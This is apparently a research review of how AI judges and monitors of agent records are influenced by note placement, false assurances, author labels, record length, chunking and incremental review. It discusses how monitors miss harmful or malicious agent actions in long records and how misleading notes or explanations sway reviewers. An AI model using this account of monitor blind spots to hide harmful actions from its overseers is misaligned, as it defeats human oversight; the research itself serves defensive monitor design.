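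Separate verification is also a promising remedy. Liu and Gao had one call check every note against the code, then showed the reviewer which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's catch rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. The gain for a Qwen model was half as large and not statistically significant. Rewording the notes as claims to verify at first raised the catch rate from 64% to 82%, but on new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

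### Labels on the author and the task

Information irrelevant to the work can also affect a verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code but varied the author label (average effect 18%), the task description (33%) and the earlier verdict (24%). These labels mostly changed how readily the models flagged code, not how well they detected flaws. Other research reviewed by Liu and Gao found that deliberately worded material can shift AI code reviewers' verdicts.

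Developers can't rely on a judge's stated reasons to find out what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving an author's age systematically changed verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned age in their reasons. Some judges did write that they were deferring to an expert. Gender labels had no systematic effect, and the labels that did matter had more influence on creative writing, where the standards are open-ended.

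### Could the note still work through primacy?

A defender of the first view can accept nearly all of this. Most of the notes in the expert-note study were in the system prompt, ahead of the record, where an anchor should be strongest. A credible claim could anchor more strongly than a doubtful one, in which case content and position would both matter.

Brown and colleagues tested placement by putting one strongly worded note at different points in 138 failed runs. They again used Sonnet 4.6 and counted error types, not verdict changes.

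| Where the note stood | Who appeared to write it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The developer | 77% |
| After the record | The user | 66% |
| After the record | The agent | 43% |
| Five places within the record | The agent | 34% |
| Twenty-five places within the record | The agent | 42% |

The main text describes the 43% as the result for a note in the middle of the record, but the appendix places that note at the end. That means the user's note and the agent's note stood in the same place, so the 22-point gap between them comes from the apparent speaker. The gap between the system prompt and the user's note at the end is only 12 points. It is in the direction primacy predicts, but the speaker changed there too, and models generally treat system prompts as more authoritative than user messages. The test is therefore compatible with a modest primacy effect but doesn't demonstrate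 one.

Changing the source from an expert to an earlier AI judge, with the position fixed, moved the score by 42 points. The size of a content effect depends on which versions the researchers chose to compare, and there is no neutral way to decide which change of position is equivalent to a given change of source. The result therefore doesn't establish that content matters more than three times as much as position.

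The note at the end was also early in one sense, because these judges used tools and began their own investigation only after reading the whole prompt. They read the note before querying the database or running the tests. A strong effect from a note at the end could therefore come from its anchoring the investigation that followed. To rule this out, the note would have to arrive after the judge had finished investigating.

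How the judges failed doesn't settle the matter either. When a judge states the right conclusion and then overrules itself, it has evidently understood the evidence, so this looks like deference rather than an early impression distorting its reading. Other cases that the study also classes as over-trust look more like Asch's account of first impressions. In one, an agent's research answer named a web page in a footnote but didn't give its address. Without the note, the judge called this borderline and passed the run, but after the note it treated the same footnote as a failure.

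The best evidence against primacy comes from a small part of the static-analysis study. Liu and Gao had the DeepSeek model audit each function and commit to a verdict before it saw any notes, then reconsider with the notes. If false assurances worked mainly by shaping how the model read the code, committing first should have removed most of their effect. It raised the catch rate under false assurances by only about 5 percentage points, while checking the claims in a separate call raised it by 13 points on the same functions. A false assurance evidently didn't need to come first to mislead the model. But the test covered only one model and short functions, and a reviewer that has read hundreds of thousands of tokens of a record might be less likely to change its first verdict, or more likely.

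## Whether extra material makes reviewers miss faults or reject more

In two studies from 2026, reviewers rejected more work, including work with nothing wrong with it, when they had more steps to approve or read a longer account of how carefully the work had been checked. The primacy view often assumes that innocent-looking material makes a reviewer less suspicious, which would instead lower both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. Neither study tests primacy directly, because neither moved the same material between the start and the end of a record.

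### Reviewing one planned step or eight

In August 2026, Han and colleagues studied reviewers that approve an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. They took a correct plan and replaced one action that changes the database with a wrong one, keeping the original plan for comparison. Some wrong actions affected another customer's order, some got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange, and some did something the customer hadn't asked for. The database would have accepted them all, so no error message would have revealed the fault.

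Reviewers saw each pair at five lengths: 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 steps. The altered step always came last, so in the longest version seven correct steps preceded it. The faulty plan and its clean twin went to the reviewer in separate calls. The main score was

J = catch rate − false-rejection rate

which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that can't tell the twins apart, including one that rejects everything. There were six reviewers and two domains, an online shop's customer service and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code.

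The table gives the results in the shop for Llama-3.3-70B, the main reviewer. The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published rates with Dong and colleagues' formulas.

| Steps reviewed | Catch rate | False rejections | J | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 1.13 | −0.69 |
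| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 0.51 | −1.12 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 0.37 | −1.70 |

With eight steps, the reviewer had its highest catch rate, 97%, but it also rejected 29 of the 31 clean plans (93.5%). If only its criterion had changed between two steps and eight, that catch rate would have come with about 58% false rejections. The actual rate was much higher, so the reviewer also became worse at telling faulty plans from clean ones. The estimate is rough because there were only 31 clean plans, but even if the true false-rejection rate were 79%, the bottom of the 95% interval, d′ would be only about 1.1.

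The other reviewers followed the same pattern. In both domains, all six had their best J at one or two steps.

| Reviewer | Shop: 1 step | Shop: 2 steps | Shop: 8 steps | AppWorld: 1 step | AppWorld: 2 steps | AppWorld: 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.346 | 0.602 | 0.035 | 0.501 | 0.336 | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.277 | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.365 | 0.361 | 0.050 |
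| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.666 | 0.501 | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.781 | 0.674 | −0.010 | 0.410 | 0.255 | 0.199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.953 | 0.806 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.375 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.858 | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.240 | 0.199 |

Han and colleagues also asked the reviewers for an error probability from 0 to 100 and measured how often a faulty plan scored higher than a clean one. In the shop, this measure fell for every reviewer between two steps and eight (for Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.99 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance). In AppWorld, it did not detectably change for five of the six reviewers. The longer reviews therefore clearly reduced reviewers' ability to tell faulty plans from clean ones in the shop, while in AppWorld much of the change after two steps may have been in how readily reviewers rejected plans.

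### What the longer reviews took away

The typical prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens when the reviewer had one step to review to 3,264 when it had eight. The same correct steps came before the altered one in every version. In the one-step version, they appeared as history, along with their results. In the eight-step version, seven of them were plans that the agent had not yet carried out, so their results were missing and the reviewer lacked much of the evidence it needed to check them.

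Han and colleagues tested how much the missing results mattered by giving Llama the results that the earlier steps would have produced. At eight steps in the shop, false rejections fell from 93.5% to 29.0% and the catch rate fell from 97.0% to 78.0%. J rose from 0.035 to 0.490, and d′ from 0.37 to about 1.3. In AppWorld, false rejections fell less, from 81.5% to 62.5%. Padding the eight-step shop prompts with meaningless text to replace the lost tokens did not help, with false rejections at 96.8%.

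Reviewers had instructions never to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, but they did so more often as the plans got longer. When Llama had the option to defer, it did so on 19 of the 31 clean eight-step plans in the shop, and it gave a missing observation as the reason for 18 of those.

This is good evidence about what reviewers do when they can't check the steps they are shown. It is much weaker evidence on whether good early work reassures a reviewer, because the early work was equally good in every condition.

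One of the study's side results looks like a recency effect but may come from over-rejection and the scoring method. In eight-step plans in the shop, Qwen2.5-14B caught every error in the last step but only 24% of those in the fourth. It also rejected every clean eight-step plan, so its perfect score on last-step errors isn't evidence that it detected them. Reviewers had to return the longest safe opening stretch of the plan, so stopping anywhere before the end would reject a faulty last step, even if the reviewer stopped for a bad reason. Stopping at step six would presumably not count as catching an error in step four, which may explain the low figure for that step.

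The false rejection rate also depends on where the correct plans come from. When Llama reviewed correct plans that an agent had drafted itself, with all the earlier steps carried out, it wrongly rejected 9% at one step, 29% at three and 28% at eight. Longer reviews still produced more false rejections, but the rate stayed far below 93.5%.

### Reassuring accounts that raised suspicion

*Beyond Accuracy*, from September 2026, comes closer to testing reassurance. Chen and colleagues gave each reviewer a request for a restaurant, several candidates, a set of customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The correct recommendation met all three criteria, while the faulty one was too expensive, and a customer had complained in a review about an $80 meal there. In all 19 tasks, the faulty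 recommendation broke one criterion, and a customer review revealed it.

The researchers then varied the assistant's account of its own checking, which always supported the recommendation. It had four levels:

- no account
- a four-step summary
- a longer account that went through the criteria one by one
- the longer account plus a claim to have re-examined the decisive criterion, which was false whenever the recommendation was faulty

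Reviewers caught 99.3%, 99.5%, 100% and 100% of faults at the four levels, and in 98% of catches they named the criterion that was broken. The false alarm rate rose from 39% without an account to 60% with either of the longer ones. If such accounts reassured reviewers, both rates should have fallen.

With catch rates this close to 100%, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of sensitivity. The correction for rates of exactly 100% also affects the d′ values, so the slight rise in d′ mentioned earlier means little. The false-alarm rate is more informative because it started at 39% and had plenty of room to move either way. It rose, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the extra material reassured reviewers.

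Most of the increase came from three open-weight models. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma-3-27B. They rose much less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, by 8 and 11 points, and neither increase was statistically clear. The Claude models are stronger than the other three and also share a developer, so the study can't show what made them more robust.

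One reason for the rejections resembles what Han and colleagues found. The restaurant reviews in these conditions did not name the restaurant, and about 60% of the reasons the AI reviewers gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't match the evidence to the options. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason. With the most elaborate account, it cut Qwen's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65% and Gemma's from 58% to 30%.

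Elaborate accounts still increased false alarms after the names were added, from 25% to 65% for Qwen and from 5% to 30% for Gemma. Some reviewers seem to have treated a claim as a reason to reject if no review had confirmed it. Length alone probably doesn't explain the increase, since the longest account did not produce more false alarms than the one before it.

### Explanations that made reviewers more lenient

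Supporting text can also make judges accept more answers, as the primacy view predicts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Adding an ordinary explanation in support of a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to about 29%. False rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to about 12%. The judges' criterion moved about 0.4 toward acceptance, while their average d′ did not clearly change.

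The judges in this study became more lenient, while the reviewers in *Beyond Accuracy* became more suspicious. One likely reason is that the restaurant reviewers had clearer evidence. They could read the decisive complaint and caught nearly every fault without any account. The image judges missed most wrong answers even before seeing an explanation, so they had more reason to rely on one. This fits Asch's idea that context matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

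What the text said also mattered. When Cai and colleagues replaced the explanation with generic filler, the judges moved slightly toward rejection. When they used an explanation written for a different question, all 14 judges became more willing to reject, and false rejections rose by 30.7 points. More text therefore doesn't have one fixed effect. Relevant support made most judges more lenient, and text that didn't fit the answer made them stricter. (Even relevant support made Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna reject more wrong answers.)

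The prompt placed the image before the answer and its explanation, so the judges received the decisive evidence before they reached the misleading text. Primacy is therefore a poor explanation for the text's influence.

### Labels that move catches and false alarms together

In a code-review study published in June 2026, Shahriar and colleagues started each prompt with a statement about the author, task or earlier verdict and put the code after it. For C and C++, the test set had 435 functions with a known flaw and 435 without.

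In most models, a reassuring statement lowered the number of flags. Compared with a prompt that had no such statement, the share of flaws Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught fell by 12 percentage points when the prompt said an earlier analysis had found the code safe. GPT-5.2's share fell by 9 points when the prompt gave the earlier verdict as "vulnerable", even though that statement was alarming. The results are consistent with the idea that an opening claim can act as an anchor in some models, but every statement came first, so they can't show whether being first mattered.

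Across the 48 combinations of model, type of statement and wording, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.994 points for each extra point in the catch rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to turning a volume knob.

The comparison is reasonable, but the models had little ability to tell flawed functions from sound ones in the first place. Half of the functions were flawed, so random flags would be right about 50% of the time. The models' flags were right 49% to 55% of the time. When a reviewer is this close to guessing, its catches and false alarms will rise and fall together almost regardless of what causes the change. The study therefore can't rule out that a reassuring opening would reduce the sensitivity of a more capable reviewer.

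An average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. With one wording of the author statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 flaws only when the author sounded expert and 15 others only when the author sounded inexperienced. The catch rate barely changed, although the author's apparent expertise seems to have affected 27 verdicts. Early material could likewise make a reviewer stricter on some records and more lenient on others, so an order test should compare verdicts on each record as well as overall rates.

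### High catch rates with no detection

Mohammadi measures detection with paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty records a judge flags minus the share of the original clean runs it flags. In the simulated support desk, a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of 400 records. It caught 99% of the faulty records but also flagged 100% of the clean runs, so its paired discrimination was about zero.

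Only the clean runs revealed this problem. Requiring the judge to point to the fault would not have fully exposed it, because the judge named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty records it flagged. The judge evidently picked up some information about where the fault was, but that information did not affect whether it raised a flag.

Catch rates can also shift for reasons unrelated to the record. When given only the request and the reply, the larger judge described earlier, Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 34% to 76% of faults it could not see. When Mohammadi reran it two months later on a newer version of the serving software, it flagged 20% to 26%. Its paired discrimination was zero both times. If an order test counted only catches, a shift like this between two batches could be mistaken for a primacy effect.

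One of Mohammadi's comparisons is more directly relevant to innocent openings. In some runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly and then added a false promise to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. In one of these runs, the judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. The good early work may have swayed the judge, but this result doesn't establish that.

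But judges that saw only the request and reply did about as badly. When two versions of the judge had the same step-checking instructions, the one that saw the steps scored only 0.04 higher on paired discrimination for faults visible in the reply (95% interval for the difference from −0.07 to +0.16). If the correct steps had strongly reassured the judge, it should have done worse with them. The steps also contained evidence that could help it, though, which could have offset a small reassuring effect.

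Rule-based monitors can have a similar problem. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector with 847 fixed patterns on records of coding agents that at some point did something harmful. The detector flagged 86% of these records, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came from harmless steps before the violation. A study that recorded only whether the detector flagged each record would count those alerts as catches.

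The clean records need checking too, because some apparent over-rejection may be a reviewer correctly rejecting a program that was wrongly labelled correct. Jin and Chen reported that models rejected many more correct programs when they had to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the test on benchmarks with audited labels, and the extra tasks raised false rejections by 5.4 percentage points. After further label corrections, the rise was only from 3.7% to 5.9%.

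Models also reject good code for bad reasons. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists such reasons, including inventing a requirement and treating slow code as faulty when nobody had asked for speed.

### From short records to long ones

All of this evidence comes from short material. Han and colleagues' longest reviews covered eight planned steps, Mohammadi's correct runs had six, and the StepShield records averaged about 13. The fault was also often easy to find, because it was in the last step or because the decisive evidence was one of a few short reviews. But Martin and Roger found that monitors missed many more harmful actions in sessions of several hundred thousand tokens.

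These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the reviewers had different jobs. A reviewer that must approve a refund before it happens can treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse. A monitor searching a finished session for harm will usually pass it if it finds nothing. Losing track of the evidence could therefore make the refund reviewer reject valid requests and the monitor miss faults, even if the opening has no special influence on either. Martin and Roger also capped false alarms at 2%, so their monitors could show little over-rejection of the kind Han and colleagues found.

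Accuracy that stays the same as records get longer doesn't necessarily mean that length has no effect. In one of Xu's tests, monitors saw a single run that didn't contain enough information to reveal a data leak. Their accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as the records grew from 2 to 64 turns, because they were guessing even at 2 turns. Testing whether a long opening makes a fault harder to detect requires a reviewer that can detect the fault in a short record.

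## Whether reading in pieces weakens or strengthens the pull of early material

Reading a long record in pieces can weaken or strengthen the influence of early material, depending on what passes from one reading to the next. When a reviewer judges each chunk independently, the opening doesn't affect most of its judgments, but it misses faults that are visible only when several steps are read together. When the reviewer carries a summary from chunk to chunk, an early misreading can persist after the original text is gone. In incremental review, the reviewer sees the opening again at every check. Nobody appears to have compared these three methods on the same agent records while controlling the order of the material, so the evidence comes mostly from question answering, short criminal cases and search tasks.

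### Where early material can still reach the verdict

When a record is split into independent chunks, the reviewer reads each one in a separate call, and a fixed rule combines the results, for example by flagging the record if any chunk is flagged. The reviewer doesn't see the opening when it reads chunk 40, so the opening can affect that reading only indirectly. Developers often attach the task description, or a note from an earlier reviewer, to every chunk. The agent may also repeat an early claim later, such as that all the tests passed. And if another model, rather than a fixed rule, combines the chunk reports, it reads them in some order and could give the early ones too much weight.

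With a carried summary, the reviewer reads the first chunk and writes notes. It reads each later chunk together with the notes, rewrites them, and bases its verdict on the final version. The opening text is gone after the first call, but the reviewer's conclusions from it can remain in every later prompt. The reviewer also has to choose what to keep before it has seen the decisive evidence. An early impression could therefore have more influence than in a single reading, where the original text is still available when the reviewer writes its verdict.

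In incremental review, each check covers the whole record so far. If every check is a fresh call, the opening is in the same place each time and no earlier verdict carries over. If the checks share a conversation, the reviewer also sees its own earlier verdicts. Experiments by Temkit and by Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that earlier verdicts can shift later ones.

### What independent chunks lose

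Mohammadi's refund fault, in which the agent pays without checking eligibility first, shows the main weakness of reviewing chunks independently. If the refund and the steps before it fall in different chunks, the refund's chunk looks the same in a faulty run and in its clean twin, so the reviewer's sensitivity to this fault is zero, however good the model is. It can flag every refund whose check it can't see, or none. Han and colleagues found that reviewers rejected far more correct plans when the results of earlier steps were missing, so some reviewers would probably flag too many refunds.

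How often this happens depends on the distance between the relevant steps. If two steps are d tokens apart and chunks are C tokens long, the chance that both land in the same chunk is

1 − d/C

and it is zero once d is larger than C. (This treats each step as a point and the chunk boundaries as random.) Steps 2,000 tokens apart stay together 60% of the time in 5,000-token chunks and 96% of the time in 50,000-token chunks. Steps 20,000 tokens apart never share a 5,000-token chunk. Overlapping the chunks solves the problem for any gap shorter than the overlap. It does little for widely scattered evidence, though. If three relevant steps could each be anywhere in a record cut into ten equal chunks, all three fall in the same chunk only 1% of the time.

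Some faults leave a little evidence in many places instead of depending on a relation between steps. For these faults, the rule for combining chunk scores matters. Suppose a reviewer gives each of ten chunks a suspicion score, and the developer sets the threshold so that 2% of clean records are flagged. One kind of faulty record has strong evidence in a single chunk (d′ of 3), and another has weak evidence in all ten (d′ of 0.5 each). If the scores are normally distributed and independent, the catch rates are as follows.

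| Rule for flagging the record | Strong evidence in one chunk | Weak evidence in all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any single chunk scores high enough | 56% | 8% |
| The ten scores add up to enough | 13% | 32% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A rule based on the single worst chunk is better for finding a concentrated fault, while a rule that adds up the scores is better for finding a scattered one. Neither rule helps with the refund, because no chunk contains evidence of the fault on its own.

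Flagging a record whenever any chunk gets a flag also increases false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of clean records with 100 chunks. Keeping the false alarm rate for these records at 2% requires a rate of about 0.02% per chunk, and a threshold that strict will make the reviewer miss some real problems it would otherwise catch.

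Chunking both removes the record's opening from later chunks and shortens the input, so better results from chunking wouldn't show that the opening had been anchoring the verdict. An experimenter could separate the two effects by attaching either the opening or neutral filler of equal length to each later chunk. If the reviewer caught fewer problems only with the real opening, the opening's content would be responsible.

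### What a carried summary keeps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEMAGENT*, trained two Qwen2.5 models to read text in 5,000-token chunks and replace a memory of about 1,000 tokens with a new one after each chunk. The training rewarded the models for correct final answers, so they had to learn which facts to keep.

Models trained to read in pieces and carry a summary forward did well on questions that require facts from more than one article. The larger model answered 80% correctly when the input had about 7,000 tokens and 71% when it had 3.5 million. At 448,000 tokens it still answered 80% correctly, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size with a million-token window, reading everything at once, answered 9%. So a carried summary can prevent much of the accuracy loss on long inputs, at least when the reader knows the question in advance and the answer is a short fact. Untrained models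 using the same procedure still got much worse as the input grew, so a developer who only tells an ordinary reviewer to take notes shouldn't expect the same results.

Yu and colleagues placed the relevant facts in two groups, for example both in the first fifth of the input, both in the last fifth, or one at each end. Average accuracy was within 3 percentage points of accuracy with a random arrangement, which is good evidence that the memory doesn't generally favor early facts. The experiment doesn't test whether an early impression changes how the model interprets later evidence, because none of these facts gave the model a reason to favor one answer before it read the other facts.

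One failure, which the researchers classify as primacy bias, comes closer to that. The question asked for the population of the "country" that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. The expected answer was 9,984, the population of Brown County, Kansas. At turn 1, the model wrote in its memory that the question was about the United States. By turn 617, the memory listed the US population, about 327 million, as the answer. By turn 728, it also contained the county's population, only a few lines from the wrong answer, but the model did not reconsider its reading of the question and kept the US figure.

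A reviewer could make the same kind of mistake about an agent's task. It might write in its first notes that the agent had permission to change a customer database, then read a later message showing that the permission covered only a test copy. If the reviewer has treated the permission as settled, it may record the later message without changing its view of what the agent did.

Still, the lake example is weak evidence for primacy. The researchers selected this single case and don't report how common such failures were. The error is also easy to make, because the lake is in the United States and most people would read "country" that way. A model reading the whole input at once might well have given the same answer.

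Early material can also affect the answer by using up limited memory. In another failure, the question was where the former employer of the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. By turn 60, the model had filled its memory with the headquarters of irrelevant companies. At turn 289, it read that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai and added this at the end of the memory, where the length limit cut it off. It later attached the wrong city to the company, and at turn 433, when it read that Warrier had worked for the company, it gave that city as the answer. The early entries left no room for the correct fact, but they hadn't persuaded the model of anything. If a reviewer's notes filled up in the same way with minor oddities from the start of a record, and a serious fault was cut off, its verdicts would show the same pattern as primacy for a different reason.

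A carried summary can lose early material too. At turn 143 of another run, the model read that the actor Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother, but didn't keep this because it had no reason yet to think it mattered. At turn 215, it learned that Doyle-Murray was the guest star the question was about, but it no longer had the brother's name. In the refund case, a reviewer would have to note the missing eligibility check before knowing that a refund was coming. It might do this if it organised its notes around the desk's rules, but probably not if it noted only what looked suspicious at the time.

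### Recording facts before judging them

A possible safeguard is to keep conclusions out of the notes. *Paranoid Monitors* tests a two-stage method in which a model first extracts facts into a ledger and only then judges them. The researchers used artificially lengthened records from a bank-transfer task in which some agents acted maliciously. They measured the suspicion gap, the average score of malicious records minus that of harmless ones.

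Beyond 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors gave harmless records higher scores than malicious ones. With the ledger, the gap between the average scores of malicious and harmless records rose from about zero to more than 1.5 in records of over 50,000 tokens, for every model tested. This is encouraging, but a gap in average scores doesn't measure sensitivity, because a gap of 1.5 separates the two groups well only if scores vary little from record to record.

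The experiment doesn't test primacy, but a ledger would remove one route by which early material could have too much influence. An entry such as "The agent received write access to the test database at step 3", rather than "the agent is authorised", leaves the later judgment open. The judging model still reads the ledger from top to bottom, so an order effect could reappear. But the ledger would be much shorter than the record, so it would be easy to test in several orders.

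### Checking the record as it grows

Martin and Roger tested incremental review as a way to catch harmful actions that reviewers miss in long coding sessions. Reviewing at more points helped, because each harmful action was then near the end of the input in at least one review.

Incremental review doesn't remove the opening. In a fresh call, the same innocent early work still comes before the harmful action, and only the amount of text after the action changes. The improvement therefore fits the dilution view better than the anchoring view. It doesn't show that first impressions weakened, or whether the opening still had some influence.

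Incremental review also gives a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 2% of clean records, ten checks together will flag 2% of clean records if they all err on the same ones, and 18% if their errors are independent. The real figure is probably in between, because the checks share most of their text. Developers need to measure the false alarm rate for the whole series of checks, not just for one.

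A simpler remedy was to insert a reminder after each tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped monitors catch the obvious ones, but not the subtler ones in MonitorBench when 300,000 tokens of ordinary work came both before and after them. A reminder can presumably restore attention to the instructions, but the monitor still has to recognize an ambiguous action as harmful.

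Martin and Roger also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1, an older model, on examples of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on real sessions with synthetic one-line harmful actions greatly improved detection of very similar actions in the test, but produced no statistically significant gain on MonitorBench actions that came after long ordinary work. The other training set contained artificial logs, such as records of company spending, along with a policy on whose purchases needed approval. It made the model slightly better at finding the obvious actions but worse on MonitorBench, and more varied logs didn't help either. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to notice out-of-place commands without making it a better judge of long records in general.

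All the harmful actions in these experiments occupied a short stretch of the record. Martin and Roger suggest that actions spread over the whole record could be even harder to detect. Incremental review at least keeps all the earlier steps available, unlike reviewing each chunk independently.

### Whether an early verdict entrenches itself

Some incremental reviewers give a verdict at every check and continue in the same conversation. In the closest test of this, models that gave an early judgment changed their minds more readily, although anchoring predicts that an early "no problem found" should make a reviewer slower to do so. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the order varied. The models rated the probability of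 guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or both after the first part and at the end. The human comparison data came from an earlier study in which legal professionals and lay people judged the same cases.

The table shows how many points higher the average final rating was when the incriminating part came last. A positive number means recency.

| Who gave the ratings | One rating at the end | An earlier rating as well |
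| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Every group showed recency, and the gap was larger when the models had already given a rating. The gaps are approximate because the mix of cases differed slightly between conditions, but the interaction between order and rating procedure was significant in both models after adjusting for the case. Giving an early rating evidently didn't make the models stick to their first view. The larger gap resembles the contrast effect in Hogarth and Einhorn's model, in which a belief that has already moved one way reacts more strongly to evidence for the other side.

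Asking GPT-4o for an earlier rating also raised its final rating of guilt in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating part came first and 1.27 when it came last. An incremental reviewer with the same tendency would flag more records simply because it made more checks. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points but left most of it in place. The changes in wording had no consistent benefit across the two models.

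These cases were a few paragraphs long, and the models had to give a number without writing out any reasoning. The ratings had no correct answer to compare with, so the results can't distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a shift in criterion. The results do make it less plausible that asking for an interim verdict is enough to make a reviewer stick to it.

Another study suggests that human results are a poor guide to how an AI reviewer will behave. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether it matters if a judge updates its belief during the evidence or only at the end. This difference helps explain why people show primacy in some tasks and recency in others. They found that query timing biased models and people in opposite directions, and that many models diverged from the human pattern. Newer models also showed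 stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

Both findings are in tension with the results from the criminal cases, where order swayed the models in the same direction as people and GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to it than GPT-4o. Differences in tasks and models presumably explain some of the disagreement. For now, a developer can't assume that an upgrade will reduce the effect, or that the effect will run in the direction human experiments suggest.

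### Reviewers that choose what to read next

A reviewer with search tools also reads in pieces, but it decides which pieces to read and when to stop, so an early result can affect which evidence it collects and how it judges that evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* measures this with ten models in the task described earlier, where a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer swap places on the first page of search results.

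The table shows how much more often each model gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. In the comparison condition, the prompt contained all five relevant documents, starting with either a right or a wrong one. The last column covers searches with the wrong document first.

| Model | Order effect when searching (points) | Order effect with all evidence supplied (points) | Searches ending without a choice | Wrong answers after opening the right document |
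| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% |

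The effect was statistically clear for all nine models in the table when they searched, but only for Qwen3-Next when they received all the evidence at once. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, showed an effect of 9.6 points when searching, but it returned so many empty responses that the true figure could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5. It showed no effect when it received all the evidence at once.

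The results don't establish that reading step by step causes primacy or that reading everything together prevents it, because the two conditions also differed in other ways, as the researchers point out. Agents reading step by step had only three tool calls for both searching and opening documents. An agent that searched once and opened two documents could end up with a tie, with one document for each answer. Agents given all the evidence together had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Order should matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced, so the tie could explain much of the difference. Some models given all the evidence also avoided wrong answers by not choosing at all, which left little room for an order effect to appear. GLM-5 did so in about two-thirds of those trials.

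The errors had different causes in different models. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those. Making a reviewer read further might therefore help a model like Opus 5, while a model like Sol would need help weighing what it had already read.

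An earlier version of the test supports this for Opus 5. When a loophole let agents make more than three calls, Opus 5's order effect was 7 points, and it rose to 36 points once the limit applied to every call. The other models' order effects changed by 8 points or less. A tight limit on reading can evidently make some reviewers depend more on whatever they find first.

Another experiment in the same study started agents with either a history of ten search steps that led nowhere or a history of neutral searches. The dead-end history made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search, by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and by 3.6 to 17.4 points for the other seven. The two histories were equally long, so length can't explain this. When agents instead received the earlier work as a written summary, attributing it to someone else made no detectable difference. A new reviewer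 given an earlier reviewer's notes may therefore inherit the direction of the investigation along with the facts.

The researchers also had a user suggest a wrong answer before the search began, which lowered accuracy in six of nine models. Adding one sentence that told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 to 40 points in four of those models, but lowered it by 10.5 points in MiniMax M2.5. Developers would need to check that the instruction doesn't make their own reviewer less accurate.

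### The reading cost for a 500,000-token record

The procedures differ greatly in how much text the reviewer has to process. For independent chunks, the total is the length of the record plus one set of instructions per call. A carried summary adds the notes to each call. In incremental review, the reviewer reads the early text again at every check, so for a record of N tokens with a check every m tokens, the total without instructions is

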